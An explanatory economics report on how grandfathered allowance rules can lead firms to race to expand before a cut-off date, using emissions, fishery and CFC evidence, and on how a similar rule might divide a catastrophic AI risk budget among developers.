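# Racing to build up activity before an AI risk allocation rule takes effect

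## What is a baseline rule, and how could one divide catastrophic AI risk?

When a government sets a cap on the total that many actors together may emit, catch or pump, it also has to decide each actor's share, called an allowance. Regulators have capped sulphur dioxide from power stations, carbon dioxide from factories, fish catches and groundwater pumping. They have usually given larger allowances to those who emitted, caught or pumped more during an earlier stretch of years, called the baseline period. The last day of that period is the cut-off date. A baseline rule is any rule that ties allowances to activity in a baseline period. The most common kind is grandfathering, in which the regulator gives allowances away free, in proportion to past activity.

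Such rules take years to write, and the people who will have to obey them can often anticipate them. A company that expects this year's activity to decide its allowance has a reason to do more this year. In this report, expanding to get a larger future allowance is called a baseline race. A company that cuts back early may get a smaller allowance, which is called the early-action penalty. The same problem could arise if governments capped the risk of catastrophe from AI and divided the permitted risk among developers according to their past activity.

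### Ways to share out a cap

In most emissions markets, an allowance is the right to emit one ton of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and its owner may use it or sell it. C2ES's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Allowance Allocation*, a policy brief for the US Congress, put the value of the allowances in a national scheme at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. How the allowances are divided therefore matters a great deal to the recipients, even though the cap fixes total emissions under any division.

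Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, wrote most of the usual methods as one formula:

A = F + θe

Here A is an actor's free allowance, e is its activity before the scheme starts, F is a fixed amount that every actor receives, and θ (theta) is the amount the regulator adds for each unit of past activity. A is measured in money, as the number of allowances times the market price, but the formula works equally well if A is the number of allowances.

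Under grandfathering, F is zero and θ is positive. With equal shares, F is positive and θ is zero, so past activity doesn't affect the allocation. Under a mixed rule, both are positive. In a full auction, both are zero because nobody gets anything free. Costello and Grainger also introduce reverse grandfathering, in which θ is negative. Everyone starts with the same free amount, and the regulator subtracts from it according to past activity.

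Benchmarking fits the formula less well because it ignores how much a particular company emitted. The regulator multiplies the company's output by a standard rate, such as a set number of kilograms of carbon dioxide per ton of steel. A dirty steelworks gets as many allowances as a clean one with the same output, but a steelworks that produces more steel gets more allowances. Output can therefore play the role that emissions play under grandfathering.

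Economists long treated the choice among these methods as a question of how wealth is distributed. Once trading opens, companies that find cuts expensive buy allowances from companies that find them cheap. In a market without friction, each company ends up emitting the same amount whatever the starting shares. This conclusion goes back to a 1960 paper by Ronald Coase. Costello and Grainger accept it for the period after the market opens but disagree about the years before, when companies can still change e.

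### Why governments so often choose past activity

Costello and Grainger report that almost all markets in natural resources allocate rights by historical harvest. Emissions markets have often used a similar rule, sometimes with adjustments. For example, C2ES says the American sulphur dioxide scheme based allocations on a mix of historical fuel use and performance benchmarks.

Much of the explanation is political. Large existing users are well placed to block new rules, and free allowances help win their consent. *Grandfathering environmental uses and impacts*, a synthesis of legal, economic and political research, concludes that grandfathering can be the only way to get interested parties to negotiate, though it also removes their reason to cut back before regulation begins. Firms, by contrast, dislike auctions enough that some may boycott them, according to a research summary from the University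 of Wisconsin–Madison, where Grainger teaches.

Grandfathering is also easy to run where good records exist, since the regulator can look up old figures and start the market roughly where the previous regime left off. (Where nobody has measured each firm's activity, this advantage disappears.)

Another consideration is respect for past investment. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber 2011) frames the issue as how much the law should defer to people who planned and invested expecting the old rules to continue. A firm that built a coal plant under those rules may have to close it early, and C2ES presents free allowances as one way to compensate it. Free allowances can overcompensate producers in competitive electricity markets, who may raise prices to reflect the allowances' value and keep the extra revenue.

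AI companies could make these arguments too. They have spent heavily on data centres, and cloud providers already log how many hours customers use each chip (Christoph, 2026, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*).

### What a catastrophic AI risk budget would be

A catastrophic AI risk budget is a limit on the total probability of AI-caused catastrophe that all developers together may impose over a set period. An allowance would be a share of that probability. Nobody can measure this probability directly, so a rule based on past activity would have to use a proxy, such as the amount of computation each developer had used.

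Suppose a government sets the budget at 0.9 percent over ten years and licenses three fictional developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Its rule might read: "Each developer's share of the risk budget shall equal its share of the computation that all three spend on training AI models between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028." In those two years Alder uses 600 units of computation, Birch 200 and Cedar 100, so Alder receives two-thirds of the risk budget. The table compares this division with others. All figures except the units of computation are in percentage points of probability.

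| Method | F | θ per unit | Alder (600 units) | Birch (200 units) | Cedar (100 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 0 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Equal shares | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mixed | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Auction | 0 | 0 | none free | none free | none free |
| Reverse grandfathering | 0.45 | −0.0005 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Probabilities are harder to allocate than tons of carbon, partly because they do not simply add up. If the three grandfathered risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 0.898 percent, close enough to their sum of 0.9 percent that a regulator could ignore the difference. The difference is much larger at high risk levels. In a discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter imagines developers who are each 80 percent likely to build an AI capable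 of killing everyone, with a 10 percent chance that the first to build one has made it safe. The chance of doom is 86.4 percent with two such developers and 89.28 percent with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's author adds that developers use similar technology, so their failures would probably happen together, which is another reason summing their separate risks overstates the total.

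A risk budget also renews over time, unlike a carbon budget, which shrinks because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. A commenter on *Risk contracts a crackpot idea to save the world* points out that a person who takes a small risk on Friday and survives has all of their risk to allocate anew on Saturday. An allowance of AI risk would therefore be more like a seasonal fishing quota than a share of a shrinking stock, and the length of the period it covers would matter a lot.

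A more basic difficulty is that AI companies had barely begun to state how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of their published safety policies, found that almost all scored below 10 percent on defining a risk tolerance. None expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. A regulator would therefore have to set the total acceptable risk as well as divide it.

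### What people have actually proposed

No such allocation is in force, and no government or international body appears to have formally proposed one. The clearest statement of the idea is in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an unsigned and undated web page. In its example, a company that has deployed 20 percent of AI computation gets 20 percent of a "delegation risk budget". The page lists this as one of several options, with the objection that it rewards incumbents and penalises new entrants. This is weak evidence that anyone wants the rule, but it shows how readily the carbon analogy leads to it.

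Elsewhere, "risk budget" usually means something narrower. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), it is the amount of risk that a single developer may distribute across different capabilities. For example, a company that wants better coding models might allot more of its budget to cyber-misuse. *CENTRY* (2026) applies the term to one AI system and splits the budget among its datasets, hardware and models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) covers multiple companies, but it aims for a common limit for comparing them, not a fixed total to divide among them.

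Proposals for an industry-wide limit tend to cap computation. *Taking control* (2023) proposes banning AI development above a certain amount of computing power outside a single international body, which leaves no shares to allocate above that amount. Christoph comes closer to a divided risk budget. Under his scheme, a regulator caps the computation available for high-stakes training runs, and developers trade permits for it. A developer whose safeguards do well in independent evaluations needs fewer permits for the same run. He mentions auctions and gives no role to past activity. Larsen and colleagues' "Plan A", as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reports it, caps total production of computing hardware and robots and sells the permits to the highest bidder.

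A legal proposal published in Lawfare would make all frontier AI firms share the damages when one of them causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, approximated from computation, model size and revenue. Larger firms would therefore owe more, whereas under grandfathering they receive larger permissions.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose the closest fully worked-out design in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. They want to cut energy use and help academics and small companies compete, not to prevent catastrophe. They would limit only inference, the computation a company uses to run finished models for customers, because they fear that a cap on training would damage research.

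Bornstein and Bedi describe grandfathering as A = γH, where H is a company's historical level and γ (gamma) is a fraction between 0 and 1 that shrinks the allowance over time. In the general formula that is F = 0 and θ = γ. They do not adopt it, on the ground that it gives companies less reason to invest in efficient technology. Equal shares they call unfair, because OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would get no more than a small newcomer. They also reject selling the allowances, since companies might move abroad to avoid paying. That leaves free benchmarking:

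A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, defined as the number of calculations it performs. B is a standard amount of power per calculation. C is an adjustment factor, normally 1, which the regulator could lower for a company that broke the rules the year before.

An efficient company gains relative to a wasteful one of the same size, but the allowance still grows with activity because O is the company's own computation. The formula also does not fix the sum of all allowances in advance. They cite the European practice of a two-year rolling average as a model for measuring output. Recalculating allowances from recent activity in this way is called updating, and it would let a company increase a later year's allowance by computing more this year.

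Their proof that the scheme reduces computation does not address this. In their model, a company without the scheme uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units, where a is the cost of a unit and k describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. With tradable allowances at price b, it uses (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always less. If k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7. Neither expression includes the size of the company's allowance, as one would expect from Coase's argument. But the model covers a single year and takes the allowance as given, so it cannot show what companies would do beforehand to get a bigger one.

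### Motives and dates

A burst of activity before a rule takes effect can have several causes. It is a baseline race if the extra activity is worth doing because the regulator will count it. Nash's *Allocation and Uncertainty* describes resource users who expect a restriction and behave inefficiently to secure more rights under it.

Other actors rush to avoid a coming cost or ban. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) studies freight truck buyers, who may buy early when new emission standards are about to raise prices. These buyers want a cheaper truck, and would want it even if the government kept no record of the purchase.

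The remaining motive is to qualify as an incumbent at all. When New York limited its taxis in 1937, the city gave transferable licences to the owners of cabs already licensed. Under a rule like that, being in business on the qualifying date matters most. Costello and Grainger therefore consider whether the prospect of free allowances could draw in weak firms that would otherwise stay out.

An AI developer might face all of these pressures at once, and a jump in its training would look much the same from outside whichever pressure caused it. The order of events helps to separate them. Rumours start when companies begin to think a rule is likely, and the rule is later announced. In the simplest case, the cut-off date comes next, and the rule then enters into force, when the allowances start to bind. A baseline race can run only from the first rumour to the cut-off date, because later activity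 earns no allowances. A rush to beat a cost or a ban can continue until the rule enters into force.

The first of those windows can last for years. According to Costello and Grainger, the European Union's carbon market was announced in 2001, and companies were to receive permits when it opened in 2005 based on their emissions from 2001 to 2004. So for most of four years, companies knew a market was coming while their emissions still counted towards their share of the permits.

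A government can try to prevent a race to build up activity by using a look-back baseline, which covers a period that ended before the announcement. Nash calls this retrospective allocation. It works only if firms heard no rumours of the rule in time to act on them, and Costello and Grainger doubt that many unregulated industries remain in which nobody suspects a future market. The invented AI rule lacks this protection. If the government announced it in late 2026, Alder, Birch and Cedar would know the terms before the baseline period began.

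## Why does an announced baseline pay firms to expand?

Suppose a farmer pumps groundwater in a district with no limits, and hears that the state will soon cap the total and hand out pumping rights in proportion to past use. Each extra unit of water she pumps now both waters this year's crop and enlarges a right that she can later use or sell. She will therefore pump some water that isn't worth pumping for the crop alone. Costello and Grainger open with this case. They noted in 2022 that California had passed new groundwater rules but not yet put them into force. Their model gives a condition for how far a farmer or firm in this position will expand.

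### The two-period model

In period 0 there is no regulation, and each firm emits as much as it likes. In period 1 a market may open, in which case the regulator sets a cap, gives each firm a free allowance according to the formula A = F + θe, and lets firms trade. Firms believe there is a probability ω (omega) that the market will open. They also value later money less, so the model multiplies period 1 money by a discount factor, δ (delta). If δ is 0.9, a dollar received in period 1 is worth 90 cents in period 0.

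A firm's profit rises with its emissions up to some peak and then falls. For a steelworks, the peak comes when one more ton of steel costs as much to make as it sells for. Marginal profit, the change in profit from one more unit of emissions, is positive before the peak, zero at the peak and negative beyond it. A firm that neither faces nor expects a rule stops at the peak.

Costello and Grainger solve the model backwards, starting with period 1. By then the firm can no longer change its past emissions, so its free allowances are equivalent to a fixed sum of money. Each unit it emits now uses up an allowance it could have sold at the market price, so it emits until its marginal profit equals that price, however many free allowances it has.

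In period 0 the firm can still add to its record. One more unit of emissions raises its allowance by θ, but the firm receives this later and only if the market opens, so the expected value today is δωθ. It keeps expanding until the loss on the last unit cancels that gain:

marginal profit = −δωθ

Marginal profit is negative only when emissions exceed the level that maximizes profit. So whenever θ is positive, the firm emits more than it would if there were no regulation and none expected, and the excess grows with θ.

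For example, suppose a firm's profit is 10e − e²/2, where e is its emissions. Its marginal profit is 10 − e, so without a rule it emits 10 units and earns 50. Let θ be 4 and δω be 0.5. Each unit then adds an expected 2 to the firm's future wealth, so the firm expands to 12. Its current profit falls to 48, but the two extra units raise its allowance by 8, which is worth 4 today, so it gains 2 overall.

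The extra emissions harm the firm's neighbours. Even without regulation, the firm emits more than is best for society because it ignores the harm it does to others. If each unit of emissions did 3 of harm, the best level would be 7. The firm would emit 10 if it expected no rule and 12 if it expected grandfathering, so the expected rule moves it further from the best level.

Even an unlikely rule gives firms some reason to expand. Profit is almost flat near its peak, so a small increase in activity reduces it very little. If δω were only 0.05, the firm would still expand, to 10.2. This assumes that firms can adjust by small amounts. A firm that could expand only by building a new plant might reasonably ignore a rule with a 5 percent chance of taking effect.

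A firm may also be unsure which allocation method the regulator will choose. In this model, it responds to the average θ. If it thinks grandfathering with θ = 4 and a full auction are equally likely, it behaves as if θ were 2.

### Timing and new entrants

The incentive to expand grows as the market's opening date approaches. In a longer version of their model, Costello and Grainger let firms choose their activity every year, and each year before the market opens counts equally towards the allowance. Firms receive the allowance only when the market opens, so they discount it heavily at first. With an annual discount factor of 0.95 (an invented figure), a dollar of future allowance is worth about 36 cents twenty years ahead, 77 cents five years ahead, and nearly the full dollar in the final year.

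The model uses a fixed probability that the rule takes effect, but in practice that probability would change as a bill moved through a legislature. Under the same condition, each step that made the rule more likely would lead firms to expand further. If the window lasted only a year or two, discounting would make little difference, and news about the rule's chances would matter more.

In the model, free allowances would also draw in weaker firms. A firm enters only if it expects to earn more than some minimum. Highly productive firms expect to do so without an allowance, so the newcomers are less productive firms that need the promised allowance to exceed the minimum. The fixed amount, F, always encourages entry, so even a rule with equal shares, which gives existing firms no reason to expand, could draw in new ones.

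A higher θ gives newcomers more allowances, but it also leads everyone else to emit or extract more, which can reduce newcomers' profits. A new fishing boat, for instance, would find fewer fish. Costello and Grainger conclude that a higher θ brings in unproductive firms unless this reduction in profits is large. They expect these firms to do little damage because they emit little.

### What Coase's argument leaves out

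In period 1 of the model, the starting shares do not affect final emissions, as Coase concluded. Fowlie and Perloff (2013), whom Costello and Grainger cite, found some support for this conclusion in the Los Angeles market for nitrogen oxides.

The loss of efficiency occurs in period 0, which Coase's argument leaves out. In a footnote, Costello and Grainger acknowledge that a follower of Coase could reconcile this result with his argument. Coase's conclusion requires that there be no transaction costs, and the time it takes to set up a market could count as one. A regulator who compared allocation methods only by how well the market worked after opening would still miss the efficiency lost in the race beforehand.

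Costello and Grainger's model may also miss some benefits of grandfathering. Libecap, Anderson and Arnason (2010), in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*, argue that a fishery's value depends partly on what fishers do to discover and improve fish stocks. They argue that grandfathering raises the expected return on such investment, lowers the cost of capital and encourages fishers to act together. Firms in Costello and Grainger's model choose only how much to emit or catch, so it cannot show whether these gains outweigh the losses from a race.

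### Sharing a fixed total

In the formula A = F + θe, each unit of past activity earns the same reward however much other firms do. If all firms expand, the regulator hands out more allowances in total, and Costello and Grainger let it buy back the surplus. The invented AI rule in the previous section instead fixes the total at 0.9 percentage points of risk. Suppose Birch doubles its computation from 200 units to 400 while Alder and Cedar stay at 600 and 100. Birch's allowance rises from 0.20 points to about 0.33 rather than 0.40, because its expansion reduces the allowance each unit earns. The increase comes out of Alder's and Cedar's allowances. If all three firms double their computation, their allowances don't change.

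To put this more generally, let V be the total value of the allowances, and let n identical firms share it in proportion to their activity, e. The expected reward for one more unit is then

δωV(n − 1)/(n²e)

The allowances are worth V/(ne) per unit of activity. The fraction (n − 1)/n appears because a firm's extra unit dilutes its own earlier units as well as its rivals'. Multiplying by δω gives the expected value today.

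The following example is original to this report. Four firms each have the profit function used above, 10e − e²/2, and δω is again 0.5. Each firm expands until its marginal loss, e − 10, equals the expected reward, 0.5 × V × 3/(16e).

| | No rule expected | V = 100 | V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity per firm | 10 | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| Current profit per firm | 50 | 49.6 | 32.6 |
| Share of allowances | none to share | 25% | 25% |

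With V at 1,000, each firm gives up about a third of its current profit and still gets only a quarter of the allowances, the same share it would have got if all four had stayed at 10. They expand because any one of them could gain by moving first. A firm that went to 15.9 alone would collect about 35 percent of the allowances. The larger share would be worth an extra 48 today, while the firm would lose 17 in profit.

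A single firm has no reason to race, since it gets everything whether or not it expands. With V at 1,000, two firms would each reach about 17.2, while ten firms would each reach about 13.4. Each firm expands less when it has more rivals, but the total excess is greater, at roughly 34 units for ten firms compared with 14 or 15 for two.

### A simulated race on the high seas

To gauge how large the effect might be, Costello and Grainger simulated a hypothetical market in fishing rights on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. They took 2018 satellite tracking data for 4,898 vessels that catch tuna, sharks and other open-ocean species, and treated each vessel as a firm. They inferred each vessel's productivity by assuming that its estimated catch was its most profitable choice. They set the price of fish at $1,500 a ton and the stock at 32 million tons. They also assumed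 that owners were certain the market was coming (ω = 1) and used a discount factor of 0.9.

| | No regulation | Expected grandfathering | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish stock (million tons) | 32 | 18 | −45% |
| Annual catch (million tons) | 4.8 | 3.4 | −28% |
| Welfare (annual profits, $ billion) | 3.6 | 1.8 | −50% |

The catch falls even though every owner is trying to catch more, because heavier fishing shrinks the stock. In the paper's example, a rule adds $500 to a vessel's allowance for every ton of past catch. After discounting, that is worth $450, so owners behave as if fish sold for $1,950 a ton instead of $1,500 and take 30 percent more from any given stock. The catch jumps at first, but the stock then shrinks until its growth can replace what the fleet removes. With 45 percent fewer fish, fishing 30 percent harder yields 28 percent less. The equations also imply that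 every vessel fishes harder by the same proportion, so the existing vessels' catches stay in the same ratio to one another, much as the four firms each kept a quarter share.

The simulation cannot show that fishers would actually behave this way, because it assumes that owners maximise profit and understand the coming rule. It also estimates each vessel's productivity by assuming, without testing, that its owner was maximising profit in 2018 with no regulation and no thought of a future market.

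The size of the effect also depends heavily on the chosen reward. With $100 a ton instead of $500, the stock falls by only about 9 percent under the same equations. The results describe the fishery after the race has lasted long enough for the stock to stop changing, which would take longer than the time between many real announcements and the rule taking effect.

The profit figures are another reason for caution. The simulated fleet earns $3.6 billion a year without regulation. But Sala and colleagues (2018), whom Costello and Grainger cite, estimate actual high-seas revenue at about $7.7 billion and costs at between $6.2 billion and $8 billion, which leaves a profit of at most $1.5 billion. Costello and Grainger's publisher also circulated their working paper without peer review.

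Real catch limits on the high seas have had more varied effects. Global Seafood Alliance's *A synthetic control approach to estimate the effect of total allowable catch* describes a study that found a race to fish before some limits and a decline in fishing before others. The simulation suggests that the losses could be large under plausible-looking assumptions, but it is not a forecast of their size.

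### Damage that outlasts the race

Some kinds of harm stop soon after the activity that causes them. If factories race to emit a local air pollutant that disperses quickly, the air clears once they cut back. But depleted fish stocks and groundwater take years to recover, and carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere.

Costello and Grainger illustrate this with a year-by-year version of the fishing simulation. For the first 30 years nobody expects a market, and the stock settles at about 33 million tons. Owners then spend 20 years expecting one before it opens and the regulator starts setting the most valuable catch limit each year. The stock eventually reaches about 46 million tons whichever allocation rule the owners expected. But if they expected grandfathering, the market opens with far fewer fish than ordinary unregulated fishing would have left, and the stock must first recover to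 that level. Fishers therefore lose both during the race and while the regulator rebuilds the stock.

An AI race might also add risk that outlasts the baseline period. A risk allowance may renew each period, but chips and trained models acquired during the baseline period would still exist after the cut-off date. How much of the added risk persisted would depend on whether the new rule restricted use of those chips and models.

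### When a race could raise welfare

Laplante, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas (1997), in *Strategic Behaviour of Polluters During the Transition from Standard-Setting to Permits Trading*, reach a less pessimistic conclusion. They agree that firms will raise their emissions if they expect grandfathering. But the two large firms they consider already face an emission standard, which limits pollution per unit of output, and expect the regulator to replace it with grandfathered, tradable permits.

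Because the standard stops either company from polluting more per unit, they can build up a bigger record only by making more goods. When only two companies supply a market, each holds back some output to keep the price up. The race therefore benefits customers by raising output and lowering the price. Welfare may rise overall if the harm per unit is low, since these benefits could then outweigh the harm from the extra pollution.

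When the companies differ in efficiency, the race can still lead both to raise output by the same amount. The less efficient company then gains market share, which wastes resources. The race is also stronger if one company can influence the price of permits. That company wants extra permits partly because they make it cheaper to drive up the price its rival has to pay.

Laplante and colleagues also argue that anticipation reduces, or even eliminates, the advantage that grandfathering gives incumbents over new firms. Incumbents receive permits for free, but they have to spend money on expanding to get more of them. In their analysis, firms keep expanding until further expansion brings no net benefit, so most or all of the permits' value may be lost.

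The first part of this is convincing, but the second doesn't follow from the marginal condition alone. The last unit of extra activity breaks even, but earlier units can still earn a profit. In the four-firm example with V = 1,000, the firms together sacrifice about 70 in current profit to compete for allowances with an expected present value of 500, so they lose 14 percent of that value.

The waste would be much greater if the activity had no other use and every unit lost the same amount of money. The formula for a fixed total then implies that n equal firms spend (n − 1)/n of the expected value, or three-quarters with four firms. The share of their advantage that incumbents keep therefore depends largely on how quickly expansion becomes expensive.

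The possible welfare gain is hard to extend to a catastrophic AI risk budget. Customers might well benefit from cheaper or better AI products during a race, but welfare rises only if the added harm is small compared with the value of the added output. A government that caps the risk of catastrophe presumably believes the harm is large.

### States that expect a later treaty

In the models so far, a regulator will apply a formula. Governments negotiating a treaty have no regulator, but they can face a similar temptation. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, study two regions that set their own climate policies now and expect to bargain over emissions later. A lax policy today, such as building coal plants, makes emissions more expensive to cut when the talks take place, so each region considers how its policy will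 affect its bargaining position.

An invented example shows how expanding before an agreement can be profitable. Suppose an agreement between regions A and B would be worth 40 in total, and each would have 10 if the talks failed. The gain from agreeing is 20, which they split equally, so each ends up with 20. Now suppose A builds coal plants before the talks. If the talks failed, pollution from those plants would leave B with only 4, while A would still have 10. The plants also reduce the value of an agreement to 38. The gain from agreeing is now 24, so A ends up with 22 and B with 16, which leaves A better off even though the two regions together have less.

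Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect. It is strongest for a region with a lot of bargaining power whose neighbour suffers badly from pollution. Regions with little bargaining power have a different reason to delay cleaning up. They expect to get little more than they would if the talks failed, so they plan largely for that outcome. Emissions would then be high, and clean equipment bought now would be worth less to them. If each added ton of pollution does more harm than the last, a region that commits to high emissions also makes further pollution more harmful to everyone, which would push the other region to cut back if the talks failed.

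All these effects raise pollution both before and after the delayed agreement, compared with a binding agreement made at the outset. Compared with never negotiating, a delayed negotiation can lead to either less or more pollution. In one of the paper's examples, regions buy exactly as much clean equipment early on as they would if no talks were coming, and the later agreement reduces pollution. In other cases, pollution is higher than it would be without negotiation. This differs from Costello and Grainger's result that expected grandfathering always increases emissions before a market opens.

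Under the model, an AI race may not require an announced baseline. Governments that expected a treaty limiting frontier AI could build up computing capacity to strengthen their position in the talks, even if nobody had proposed allocating risk by past activity. The analogy has a weak point, because brinkmanship works only if a state's build-up makes failed talks worse for the other side and the other side believes the state would use the capacity if there were no deal.

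Beccherle and Tirole apply their argument to pollution permits that governments issue now for use in later years. In their model, a government has a reason to sell such permits early only if it expects a negotiation, because permits already in private hands commit it to higher emissions if the talks fail. Letting companies save unused permits for later has a similar effect. Beccherle and Tirole therefore recommend that countries unable to agree on an ambitious treaty at least agree to limit both practices in the meantime.

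## Have polluters raised output or emissions to win larger allowances?

In Beccherle and Tirole's model, regions pollute more because they expect to bargain later. Something similar may have happened before the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty required countries to reduce CFC production from their 1986 levels, so a country that foresaw such a rule had a reason to produce more beforehand. CFC production did rise in the years before the treaty, though the reason is disputable. In the European carbon market, the closest thing to a direct test found no rise. Better evidence that companies respond to the promise of allowances comes from a market that was already running.

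### CFC production before the Montreal Protocol

World production of CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans, grew from 544 tons in 1934 to more than 812,000 in 1974. That year, the chemists Molina and Rowland published research showing that CFCs break down high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden then banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols, and world production fell by an average of 3.5 percent a year through 1982. From 1983 to 1987, while governments were negotiating controls, it grew by about 6 percent a year.

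Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, asked whether the coming treaty explained this reversal. They had no production figures before 1986 for individual countries other than the United States, so they treated the world as two players, the United States and everyone else, which in their data meant mainly western Europe and Japan. Using annual figures for 1958 to 1987, they estimated how many extra tons each side produced when the other produced one more ton. They allowed for national income, which affects demand, and for the price of oil, from which CFCs are made.

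| Extra tons produced per extra ton from the other side | 1958–1974 | 1975–1982 | 1983–1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Rest of the world | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.78 |

The first period ends with the discovery of ozone damage, and the last begins with the treaty negotiations. In the reading of Auffhammer and colleagues, foreign producers became more aggressive (their term for a larger response) as the treaty approached, while American producers became less aggressive. They estimate that the two changes together added about 200,000 tons of CFCs in the four years before the treaty, or about 1 percent of all the CFCs ever made. That is roughly 7 percent of world production in those four years, if one projects production from the growth rates they report.

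The timing of the changes is a serious problem for this conclusion. The foreign response had already risen from 1.06 to 1.69 by 1975–1982, when nobody was planning a treaty, and it rose by only another 0.09 during the negotiations. The American response had likewise done most of its falling by then. But the estimate of 200,000 tons compares the negotiation years with 1958–1974, so it counts the earlier changes as well. Auffhammer and colleagues themselves attribute those earlier changes to the American aerosol ban, which let foreign producers take over part of the market. If only the changes after 1982 are due to the treaty, the number of extra tons must be far smaller. (They describe the last step in the foreign response as a 13 percent increase, but 1.78 is only about 5 percent more than 1.69.)

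They did find, in a separate test, a statistically significant break in production behaviour in 1983, but the test cannot identify its cause. Their equations also do not allow for a general rise in foreign production unrelated to American production. If foreign demand for air conditioning grew faster than national income, for example, the extra CFCs would appear in the results as a stronger response to the Americans. With only five years of data for the negotiation period, it is hard to rule out such explanations.

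It's also unclear how many producers in 1983 expected a treaty. Negotiators still hadn't agreed to control CFCs in 1985, when 43 countries signed a convention without binding limits and promised to return to the subject in 1987. American and European industry groups opposed controls until late 1986, when a coalition of about 500 American producers and users changed its position. By then, most of 1986, which became the baseline year, had passed.

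The American restraint may reflect DuPont's commercial interests. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that international regulation offered DuPont, the largest CFC producer, new and more profitable markets as CFCs were becoming less profitable. If so, DuPont would have gained little from a large CFC allowance. Auffhammer and colleagues also suggest that American producers may have been ahead in developing substitutes.

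The foreign increase could have been an attempt to avoid a future cost. Producers who expect a chemical to become scarce may make more of it while they still can, whichever year the treaty uses as its baseline. Costello and Grainger list the CFC study, published by Auffhammer and colleagues in 2005, among examples of people reacting to future costs. Auffhammer and colleagues say they would need figures for individual plants or companies to examine the behaviour more closely. They also suggest that European producers may have expanded partly "on paper", by reporting more than they made.

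Some countries instead cut emissions before a treaty required it. Auffhammer and colleagues mention work by Murdoch and Sandler (1997) on such early cuts in CFCs and sulphur dioxide. These cuts are compatible with a baseline race if they came after the baseline year, because a country could then cut without losing any of its allowance. But they show that expecting a treaty doesn't always lead to more pollution right up to the day it becomes binding.

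### The years before Europe's carbon market

Costello and Grainger say only that the European Union's Emissions Trading System "may have" led firms to emit more, although the four-year window they describe seems ideal for a race.

However, the window for raising emissions was probably shorter than they suggest. *Allocation, incentives and distortions* (Neuhoff, Keats and Sato, 2006) reports that each member state wrote its own allocation plan, and that most used average emissions over three to five years between 1990 and 2002. Under those plans, a company that began to expand when it heard about the market in 2001 had at most two years in which its extra emissions could count.

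Averaging weakens the incentive further, as the British plan shows. *Allocation of Carbon Emission Certificates in the Power Sector* (Keats Martinez and Neuhoff, 2004) reports that the draft of January 2004 averaged each plant's emissions in its four highest years from 1998 to 2002 and cut the result by 22 percent. Suppose a power station emitted 100,000 tons in every year except 2002, when it emitted 110,000. The extra 10,000 tons would raise its average by 2,500 tons and its annual allowance by 1,950. Over the three years of the market's first phase, it would receive 5,850 more permits, or a little over half a permit for each extra ton.

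At the €10 permit price Keats Martinez and Neuhoff assumed, each extra ton would have earned nearly €6, or almost a quarter of the cost of generating the electricity at a typical coal plant in their paper. That was enough to matter to a company that knew the rule and the price in advance. But in 2002 companies could only guess at both, and the draft plan didn't appear until more than a year after 2002 ended.

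*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest thing to a test of what firms did. It studied French manufacturers from 1996 to 2012, using government surveys of fuel use to calculate emissions. The market covered plants above certain size limits, including any with fuel-burning capacity of 20 megawatts or more. Because the limits applied to plants rather than whole firms, the study could compare similar firms inside and outside the market. For example, a firm with a 25-megawatt plant and a 5-megawatt plant fell under the rules, while a firm with two 15-megawatt plants did not.

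Colmer and colleagues matched 149 regulated firms with unregulated firms in the same sector that were similar in size, energy use and trade, and compared how each pair's emissions had changed since 2000. If the regulated firms had raised emissions to win larger allowances, their emissions would have grown faster than their partners' in 2001–2004, between the announcement and the start of trading. The researchers found no significant difference in those years. Once trading began, the regulated firms' emissions fell relative to their partners' by 14 percent in 2005–2007 and 16 percent in 2008–2012.

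This is fairly good evidence against a large race among French manufacturers, since the same method detected later changes of around 15 percent. It might have missed a race that added only a few percent. The matching was also imperfect, because in 2000 the regulated firms still emitted about two and a half times as much as the firms they were matched with.

Two other things could have hidden a race. First, the EU did not specify which plants the market would cover until a 2003 directive. Before then, some unregulated firms may also have expected to need permits, and if both firms in a pair expanded, comparing them would not reveal it. Second, some regulated firms may have cut emissions early, which could have offset extra emissions elsewhere. Colmer and colleagues point out that industrial equipment lasts for decades, so a firm that expects a carbon price has reason to avoid buying a polluting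 machine even before the price takes effect.

They also left out power stations. Electricity accounted for around 60 percent of the emissions the market covered, according to Neuhoff and colleagues, so most of the scheme remains untested. Power companies may have been better able than manufacturers to raise their emissions, because a company with both coal and gas plants can do so by running the coal plants more.

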